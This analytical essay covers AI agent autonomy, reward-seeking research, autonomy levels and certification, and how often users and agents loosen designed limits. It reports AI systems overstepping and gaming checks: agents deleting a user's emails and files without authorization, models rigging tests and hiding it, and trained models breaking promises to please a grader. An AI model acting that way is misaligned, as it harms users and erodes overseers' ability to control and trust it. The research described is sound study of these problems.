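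The numbers are invented but the habit is real. Dan and colleagues found that testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success for all three of their models. Planning can gain weight in the same way if attempts that begin by reading the right files do better, and so can persistence if attempts that stop at the first error message score zero. Their failed runs do look persistent. The median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one, so these agents mostly failed while still trying. (Harder tasks probably account for some of that.)

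Training can make a model act less as well as more. *SciLENS* (2026) followed a research agent through 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. The agent's reward rose steeply and then levelled off. Its tool use started at about 48 calls per job, fell, rose, and then fell again as the agent became more efficient.

The method is limited in what it can create, because if all eight attempts at a task fail, they have the same score and the algorithm has no better attempt to favour. The *Beam* report puts this limit at the share of tasks that the model can solve at least once in a given number of tries. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore makes the model reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. The report also found that behaviours present before this stage help predict those present afterwards, although their frequency can change dramatically. Some of the ability to act must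 come from the earlier training on text, which includes many descriptions of people getting things done.

### The hope for readable scaffolding

In the first widely used language-model agents, the planning came from prompts that a programmer had written and could remove. In spring 2023, Auto-GPT prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and the next command at each turn. BabyAGI used one prompt to carry out a task, another to create new tasks and a third to order the list. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 mainly to predict text and answer people, and on longer jobs both programs tended to stray from the task or get stuck in loops.

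Some people who worried about AI safety hoped that agents would keep getting their agency from scaffolding, which they thought much safer than agency that came from further training. Nobody knows how to read a plan out of billions of weights. But if a model only answers one prompt at a time, and the script around it keeps it working toward a goal, then the plan is written in English in a file. A person can read it, log every change to it and stop the program when it goes wrong.

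Now that models are trained on long tasks, an inspector would learn rather little about what an agent was going to do by reading its harness. The harness mini-SWE-agent, for example, has no separate step for planning or criticism, and the model decides when to do either. Liu and Han also compared which files agents edited, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of files. Two runs of the same system scored 0.80, and two runs of one model in different harnesses scored 0.79. With different models in the same harness, the overlap fell to 0.74.

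Some oversight is still possible, because the commands pass through ordinary software that can record them, and current models usually write out reasoning before they act. The opacity of a trained-in ability also doesn't always matter. If a model produces a mathematical proof and a separate program checks it, the user doesn't need to know how the model found it. But most of what agents do, such as sending an email or choosing a supplier, has no such checker. Written reasoning can also leave things out. In the training of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitor of the model's internal activity picked up signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

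### Whether training produces drive

The swap test and the training formula concern skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that training for skill also produces something like wanting. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that as AIs become more effective "they tend to get more driven".

1. Long and difficult tasks contain obstacles that nobody listed in advance.
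2. Training rewards attempts that get past the obstacles.
3. Across many different tasks, what gets past obstacles is a general tendency to keep steering towards a result.
4. So training for success at such tasks produces that tendency, whether or not the developers wanted it.

Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes rigged its code to pass particular tests, though nobody had asked it to cheat. Users reported that it also hid the cheating. "Driven" here describes behaviour, and the argument doesn't require the system to feel anything.

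Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, but critics object to premise 3. They argue that a system can be competent at long tasks without wanting anything beyond the task. Foreshadowing in a novel, for example, takes planning over hundreds of pages, but a program could do it without caring about anything outside the book. On this view, a model can be like a calculator in a trading firm. The firm pursues profit, but the calculator only turns inputs into outputs and would work just as well for a charity. Similarly, a trained agent may pursue whatever goal its prompt contains with great persistence, without carrying any aim from one prompt to the next.

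Persistence alone can't settle this, because both sides expect it. The failed runs that kept going fit Yudkowsky and Soares's account, but a habit of working until the tests pass would explain them equally well. One difficulty in the 2023 debate was that nobody could say how to measure whether a system was still "tool-like". A better test would look for an aim that shows up across many kinds of task even though nobody put it in the prompt.

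### The evidence on reward-seeking

One candidate for such an aim is a high score from the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. As an example of reward-seeking without reward hacking, Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could rig a test but behaves well because it works out that a grader would probably catch it.

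When a grader rewards helpfulness, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same way as one that aims to help the user, which makes it hard to measure which aim a model has. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two aims by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained each copy on thousands of made-up documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then used the quotation marks it had learned the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The documents had to describe users as having the opposite preference because a model that had learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

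The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The method did worst with the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

Then they applied it to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, little changed during training. Another experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish the job.

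| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. Another group had trained models with rewards for passing tests, and those models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. They also leaned further towards the grader than the originals did. The average gap on one coding habit rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

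This supports the claim that training can produce a general aim that developers didn't ask for, but the evidence has limits, some of which Højmark and colleagues point out. The trend comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and the copies of o3 were not the product that OpenAI released. The increase was also smaller and less certain on the set of tasks that most resembled ordinary agent work. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji reported trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. Olmo's training may have been too light to produce it, or o3's may have been unusual, and one failed replication on a different model isn't enough to tell which.

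When the late copy of o3 believed that the grader valued honesty, it broke its promise far less often than the early copy did, so it also doesn't look much like a system that puts finishing its task above everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that it was still pursuing some goal of its own, and that good behaviour which depends on a grader may disappear when no grader is watching. Højmark and colleagues share that worry.

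Theory can suggest whether to expect the same effect from other training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning and others die out, and tests it on several training setups. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

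Training on many kinds of task can favor reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader checks, over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Roughly, if a developer trains on 1,000 batches of a single kind of task, a trick specific to that task is reinforced in all 1,000. If the batches are divided evenly among 100 kinds of task, each trick is reinforced in only 10, while reward-seeking can be reinforced in every batch. Reward-seeking may be very rare at the start, which delays its growth. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer it is before training, the more varied the tasks must be for it to prevail over the tricks.

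The calculation favours general strategies, but it doesn't favour reward-seeking over the others. Working out what the user wants and doing it is also useful on every kind of task. Which strategy spreads further depends on how often the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, which developers can partly control.

Developers have less control over traits they never thought to score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulated learner whose actions carried a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If stopping early usually meant failing, an agent could become reluctant to stop in the same way, even if no one rewarded it for continuing. A developer who noticed this could add training tasks in which stopping is the right answer. A deployer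 who receives the finished weights can restrict the agent's actions, but has to retrain the model to change its inclinations.

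## Autonomy as a level that designers set

The best-developed argument that autonomy is a design choice starts from the fact that people can restrict an agent without retraining its model. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent can become more capable without becoming more autonomous.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without user involvement. Because involvement can range from direct control to light supervision, counting interruptions wouldn't measure autonomy well. The paper instead uses five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

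### One agent at five levels

The worked example changes only the user's role. The model can operate a computer through its screen and has tools to browse the web, run code and write documents. It shares an ordinary computer with its user, who asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
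|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports when asked and offers code completions while the user does the research | Plans the work, and invokes or approves each action |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share, such as reading and summarising reports | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but can't take over |
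| 4. Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval | Lists in advance the actions that need approval, then approves or rejects them |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report, including data analysis and figures, and finds its own way around obstacles | Reads the activity logs and can press an emergency off switch |

Neighbouring levels can differ only in how the agent words a question. Before writing the final report, the level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report. The level 4 agent chooses a casual document in bullet points itself and asks the user only to confirm that format.

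Feng and colleagues don't think a higher level is necessarily better. Level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs an expert, and level 2 suits people who want to learn a skill, since someone practising a language gains little from having an AI translate everything. Level 4 is useful for jobs with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but see a place for it when the user's interventions would make the result worse, or when the agent runs in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world.

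The five versions are sketches, and nobody has built and compared them. Feng and colleagues also placed real products at every level as of June 2025, from Microsoft Copilot at level 1 to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, at level 5. Those products use different models and tools, so they don't show that a single agent could run at all five levels. Claude Code is better evidence for part of the range, because the same model with the same tools can run with either a person or a classifier approving its actions.

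### What other scales measure

Other researchers have also divided autonomy into levels, but they don't all measure the same thing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. Its six levels describe how much of the work a system can perform without its principal, the person or AI system it acts for. At the third level (A.2), the principal has to be ready to take control at any time, like the driver of a partly automated car. At the fifth (A.4), the system does everything itself, but only in certain circumstances.

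Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give separate scores for how much a system can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are and how many kinds of task it can handle. They observe that agents built on the same underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on their tools and environment, which supports the view that autonomy is a design choice. But their autonomy levels describe what a system can do alone, which is closer to capability than Feng's definition is.

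In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out a scale for the system's role alongside a person, from no AI at all through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. They hold that gains in capability "unlock" the higher levels but don't determine which level people choose. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may want an ordinary car for a driving lesson or for pleasure.

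The DRCF, the group of British regulators, also describes the AI system's role, using a spectrum of five levels: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. It cites Feng's paper for this spectrum, but Feng's names describe the user's role. Feng's operator is a person who directs the agent at every step, while the DRCF's is an AI system that handles a whole workflow, such as an expense claim, once a person has authorised it. Moving up the DRCF's spectrum also takes more memory, initiative and skill with tools, so it combines autonomy with capability. In March 2026, the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level.

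These differences matter when classifying a capable coding agent that must ask before running each command. It is at level 1 on Feng's scale because it executes nothing without approval. It is hard to place on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, since it could do most of the work independently but isn't allowed to.

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil avoid the problem by giving each agent two scores. One measures what the agent is technically able to do and sets a ceiling. The other is the level the company allows, after considering the possible damage, whether it can be undone and who will answer for it. They compare agents to employees who could do a task alone but still need a manager's approval. A mistaken change to a code repository is usually reversible, but a wrong command to a chemical plant may not be. If the risk is too high even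 at the lowest level, the company should redesign the application instead of deploying it.

### Certifying a level

If autonomy is a design decision, other people need a way to find out what the developer decided. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and environment. The process would work like this:

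1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
2. The outside body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate for that level. If not, it asks for a revised agent or a better case.
4. The developer applies for renewal whenever the agent or its environment changes, for instance when it gains a tool that can alter a database.

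The outside body that issues the certificate could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit or a company. Other developers, and even other agents, could read the certificate before working with the agent. Testers could also use the agent's level to choose their focus, concentrating on long-term planning at levels 4 and 5 and on how the agent decides when to ask for feedback at levels 2 and 3.

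A lower certified level doesn't always mean lower risk, as an example from Feng and colleagues shows. Some companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. A level 5 agent that can do this would count as more dangerous than a level 4 agent that can't. But if the level 4 agent could do it after one simple approval from its user, the two pose similar risks.

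### Reading the level from the code

Certificates require a reliable way to measure autonomy. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it by reading the scaffolding's code without running the agent, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of harm during a test. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents.

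In AutoGen, an agent asks for human input after every step if the "human_input_mode" setting is "ALWAYS", and doesn't wait for any if it is "NEVER". Other settings determine whether the agent can run code, and whether that code runs inside a container that separates it from the rest of the machine. Cihon and colleagues used such settings to rate an application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: its possible actions, its environment, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how well people can observe it.

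Three researchers rated the autonomy of ten applications. Seven got the highest rating for human involvement, given to agents that never consult the user. Agreement between the raters was 0.64 overall, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that AutoGen's settings don't reveal.

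The method's success supports the view that autonomy is a design choice, because much of what determines how often these agents consult a person is in code that developers wrote and can change. Cihon and colleagues also found that most applications kept AutoGen's default settings, though Composio consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a container. The designers of a popular framework can therefore affect the autonomy of many products by choosing its defaults, even though each product's developers can change them.

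The code can also mislead an inspector. An agent set to "ALWAYS" may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. In other systems, one agent talks to the user while several others run in the background set to "NEVER", so a human in the loop may not see most of the work. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They think the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

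An inspector can't tell from the scaffolding how a model will use the freedom it has. Code inspection would give two models in the same scaffolding the same autonomy score, even if one stopped to ask about an unclear instruction and the other guessed. Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a useful preliminary step, but object that it doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact.

They suggest an "assisted evaluation" instead. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The least help it needs determines its level.

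This test doesn't match their definition, because it measures how far an agent can go without its user and still do well. A certificate is supposed to show how far the agent will go. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks alone and 95% with a user's approvals. It is at level 5 if the threshold is 75% and at level 4 if the threshold is 90%, although nobody has changed its design. A better model could also raise the agent's level by solving more tasks alone. The test does detect a designed restriction if the agent fails the first round because it refuses to continue without approval. But an agent can also fail that round because it isn't good enough, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two causes.

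### How capability affects the choice

The problem with the test points to a more general objection, that autonomy and capability aren't really separable. A developer can run a weak agent without supervision, but it will probably do the job badly. Capability therefore limits which of the possible levels of autonomy are usable.

Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, but they argue that a capable agent can be effective at every level and that a less capable one can still work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. This is a good answer to the claim that capability dictates the level. It also shows that capability limits raising autonomy more than lowering it. A developer can always add approval steps to a strong agent, though this slows the work, but can't make a weak agent reliable by removing them.

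Improving a model can also change which level is appropriate. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use Feng's five levels but argue that an agent's autonomy is tied in practice to what its tools and access let it do. An agent working alone has fewer chances to have its mistakes corrected, so it should have less power to do damage. This limit is looser for a stronger model, which may be safe at level 5 on a task where a weaker model needs a person's approval.

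One case is a system that sorts documents for a public-sector organisation and emails them to the right department. In one design, an expert had to confirm each classification before the system sent the email. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers left this step out of the production version. The system now sends most items itself and refers an item to an expert only when the classifier's confidence falls below a set threshold. The designers chose this higher level of autonomy because the system had improved. If other organisations reason the same way, autonomy will tend to rise with capability, even though designers could decide against each increase.

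Safin and Balta also distinguish two ways of bringing in a person. A checkpoint stops the work at a fixed step, whatever the agent has produced. With escalation, the agent stops when it judges that it shouldn't continue alone. Ordinary software can enforce a checkpoint, but escalation depends on the agent's judgement. Morris and colleagues similarly say that their higher levels may work well only if a system has learned when to ask a person for help.

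Feng's levels 3 and 4 rely partly on this kind of judgement. The level 3 agent has to identify when the user's advice would be useful, and the level 4 agent has to recognise an action with serious consequences. Feng and colleagues list both as open questions. A user can specify some actions in advance, such as any login, and the scaffolding can then require approval for them. For other actions, the agent's actual level depends on its model as well as its design, so training can change it.

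### Who controls the level after release

Feng's definition concerns what developers design, but others can also set the level. A user may switch off the approval step or connect a new tool. With open weights, someone else can write new scaffolding and ignore the original developer's settings. Renewal partly addresses this, since a certificate becomes invalid when the agent's specifications or environment change. But it works only if somebody reports the change, and the person who made it may not hold the certificate.

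A user can also stop paying attention without changing any setting. Suppose a level 4 agent asks for approval twenty times a day, and after a month its user clicks "yes" without reading. The code, tools and certificate are the same, but the agent now does whatever it proposes. We would need usage data to know how often this happens. Because it can happen, an inspector can learn from the designed level what control a user could exercise, but not how much they actually exercise.

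Feng and colleagues recognise the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" and don't claim to have solved it. They also raise a worse possibility, that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Under their framework, users should be able to customise when an agent needs approval. Fewer requests would help if people then read each one more carefully, but the agent would also do more without approval.

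Limits on tools depend less on the user's attention. In Safin and Balta's scheme, a tool can check each request and reject any that falls outside its permitted range, even if the model keeps repeating it. A system can also save an agent's changes as a draft and leave the official record unchanged until someone confirms them. The confirmation could become a formality too, but a mistake caught beforehand is easy to undo.

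### When the user is another AI

Feng and colleagues define "user" broadly enough to include AI systems, so that their levels can describe systems made up of several agents. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot that agent's user.

As a result, a low level doesn't guarantee that any human is involved. The medical agent could be at level 1, doing nothing until the chatbot calls it and waiting for the chatbot's approval before each action. If the chatbot runs at level 5, the person gives neither agent any direction after the first question. The medical agent then has very little autonomy by Feng's definition, but a great deal by a definition based on human direction or approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has the same ambiguity because it allows the principal to be an AI system.

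Delegation can also raise a system's autonomy even when its individual agents haven't changed. Safin and Balta point out that when a specialised agent replaces a person who handled one step, the whole system operates with less human involvement. The replacement also makes errors harder to trace to anyone.

Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help people combine agents sensibly. They note that a group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. But they don't give a rule for deriving a group's level from its members' levels. To show a buyer or inspector how much human control remains, a certificate would have to cover the whole system and count only human involvement.

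## Whether the chosen level holds in use

The level of autonomy a designer sets can fail to hold in two ways. People can raise it by switching off approvals or clicking "yes" without reading, and agents can go beyond what anyone authorised. The evidence about people comes mainly from company usage data. The evidence about agents comes from test suites, users' complaints and one well-known accident involving an inbox.

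### How users loosen the settings

The fullest usage data comes from a February 2026 Anthropic study, which combined two sources. Records from Claude Code cover whole sessions. A sample of 998,481 tool calls, from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, covers more kinds of work, but the researchers couldn't link those calls into sessions. They also couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they used Claude to do the classifying and checked its labels against internal data where they could.

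At the time, Claude Code asked its user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them ran it with no approvals at all in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn in this study is a whole stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or the user cuts it off.)

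Anthropic thinks both trends arise because new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That may well be right, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that anyone is watching. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users didn't interrupt about 91% of turns, and the data don't show whether they were following the work or away during those turns. People who distrust agents may also give up long before their 750th session, so some of the rise could come from who stays rather than from users becoming more trusting.

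The median turn length stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work projects.

The rise was smooth across model releases. If capability alone determined how long Claude worked unsupervised, the curve should jump at each release and stay flat in between. A steady rise suggests causes that change gradually, such as users' trust, the ambition of the tasks they set and small improvements to the product. However, users can take weeks to discover what a new model can do, and a better model may finish the same job sooner, which shortens turns. Capability could therefore still be behind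 much of the growth, though probably not all of it.

People also supervised harder tasks less. Among customers' own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to approve steps least often in the work that is hardest to check afterwards.

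Claude also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic therefore describes the autonomy agents exercise in practice as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. The model affects when the agent stops to ask, the product supplies the defaults and the means of stopping, and the user decides what to approve and when to interrupt, which a certificate issued before release can't cover.

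### What an approval is worth

Anthropic used these findings to advise policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action. It argued that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people's ability to monitor an agent and intervene matters more. Anthropic has an interest in this advice because it sells the agents that the rules would slow down. Other companies have similar interests. The Decoder noted that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can already do more than people ask of them.

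Newer figures support part of the advice, although they come from the same company. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

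A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

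The testers weren't protecting their own files, so people doing real work might be more careful. Anthropic was also testing a feature it was about to make the default. But the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed, and a little extra care wouldn't eliminate a difference that large. A law that counts a person's click of approval as human control would therefore have a serious problem.

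The trial gives much less support to Anthropic's preferred alternative, monitoring and interrupting, because no group of testers supervised that way. Someone whose attention fades after fifty prompts may not read an activity log any more closely. There is also a hint in the same data that approval can work, since users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely a matter of taste, but people seem to read a proposal when the decision is rare and important. A rule requiring approval only for plans, or for a short list of irreversible actions, might therefore work where a rule covering every command would fail. Only 0.8% of tool calls in the February data appeared to be irreversible, so requiring approval for them needn't interrupt anyone very often.

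### When agents exceed their instructions

Even if nobody changes the settings, an agent may do things its user never authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases of this and expands them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a test for completion and at least one specific action outside the instruction. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

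The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate varied more between models, from 15.4% to 23.7%, than between harnesses, from 18.1% to 19.7%. The combination of model and harness mattered in some cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and in 18.9% in the third.

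Neither skill nor extra reasoning made much difference to how often agents overstepped. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks but still had the highest rates of completing tasks while overstepping. The overall rate of overstepping was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents overstepped less often when a malicious message urged them to (17.6%) than under the ordinary pressures of a task (23.5%), possibly because developers have trained models to resist attacks and paid less attention to plain overreach. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only an association, since agents may ask more readily on tasks where the boundary is easy to see.

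One in five isn't the rate to expect in daily use, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures and each one contains some temptation to overstep. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible in the sandbox, to test whether an agent would respect a limit that existed only in its instructions.

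*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different picture of scaffolding. In the paper, an action is overeager if the request didn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changed something or read something sensitive. In a typical scenario, the agent is asked to tidy a folder that contains two pieces of junk, some project files and the only copy of a set of passwords. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. In one run, Claude Code deleted everything. The researchers ran about 7,500 trials on 500 such scenarios, and the table gives the results for the three models they tried in all four products.

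| Share of runs with an overeager action | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

With the same weights, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Yet Zhang and colleagues found OpenHands and two other harnesses nearly indistinguishable. Differences in permissions are the most likely explanation. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands stopped to ask before continuing, while the other three products let the agent proceed. Zhang and colleagues removed that kind of difference by leaving every forbidden action possible in every harness. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks, models and versions also differed between the studies. But it suggests that scaffolding affects overstepping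 mainly through the limits it enforces, and that the model matters more once those limits are removed.

OpenHands's caution didn't obviously reduce the work it completed. It finished 74.8% of tasks, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code, though its figures leave out runs that timed out, which may make it look better than it is. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were false positives, all from one type of scenario.

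*SNARE* (2026), another test of overeager behaviour, found a rate of 19.5% across four agents and five models. Its scenarios are adapted to draw the behaviour out, so the match with Zhang and colleagues' 19.2% is probably a coincidence.

### Acting too much or asking too much

An agent can also err by asking when it should proceed. A deployer's benefit from telling an agent to be careful depends partly on whether this mistake is rarer than failing to ask when it should.

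Users complain far less about agents that ask needlessly than about agents that overstep. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to sort 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 reported failures in how an agent had handled delegated work. In 498 of them the agent went beyond the task, and in 276 it did something consequential without asking. Only 81 were about needless requests for permission or input. Mittal and colleagues warn that these counts can't establish how common each failure is. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. When the researchers showed 73 experienced users descriptions of each failure and asked which ones they had met, their answers were unrelated to how often the failures appeared on Reddit.

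*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compares models' decisions with people's more directly. Ten models read 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios. Nine of the ten models erred more often by acting when most of the students would have held back than by holding back when most of the students would have acted. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two error rates were 55% and 19%. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with 20% and 29%.

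That exception looks less reassuring when the model has to do the work itself. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged proposed actions in 48 of the scenarios, it chose to ask permission 47.5% of the time. When it was given the same scenarios as tasks, with tools and a way to contact the user, it asked in 4.2% of runs. All ten models asked less when acting than when judging. The two settings differ in several respects, so Pochampally can't say what causes the drop, but a model's judgments about when to ask are a poor guide to when it will ask.

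However, Pochampally cites two other studies in which models often refused or delayed work that the user had authorised. And if permission prompts count as asking, needless asking is probably far more common than unwanted action, because users approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code. Those prompts come from fixed rules in the scaffolding, not from the model's judgement. Agents left to decide for themselves mostly lean towards acting, while approval systems ask so often that people stop reading the prompts.

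Counting the mistakes also treats them as equally bad, but users mind some more than others. A needless question takes only a few seconds to answer, while a sent email can't be taken back. In *Assistant or Actor?*, a small study by Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), 20 students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They most wanted the agent to ask first when sending an email to a professor, rating this 4.65 out of 5 on average. They trusted it more to check a final assignment before submission, which had higher stakes but which they could verify. Some regretted that the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success.

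### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected it to her main inbox after it had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

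OpenClaw began deleting Yue's emails without waiting for her confirmation. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that nothing "humbles you like telling your OpenClaw, 'Confirm before acting'" and then watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". TechBriefly reported more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

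Yue's explanation was context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a job's history grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version. Her main inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the shorter version omitted her instruction to wait. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue added that she had earlier deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

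If Yue was right, the weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox wouldn't have filled the model's context. She was about as well qualified as a user can be, and she had explicitly asked for a low level of autonomy, which on Feng's scale meant an agent that only advises. Yet for a few minutes she could barely observe what the agent was doing.

### Limits in words and limits in permissions

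Yue used written instructions first to forbid the deletions and then to try to stop them. Both could work only if the model received and acted on them. The deletions ended only when she terminated the program, which did not depend on the model's response. If she had given the agent an account that could read mail but not delete it, the mail server would have rejected every deletion, whether or not the model retained her instructions.

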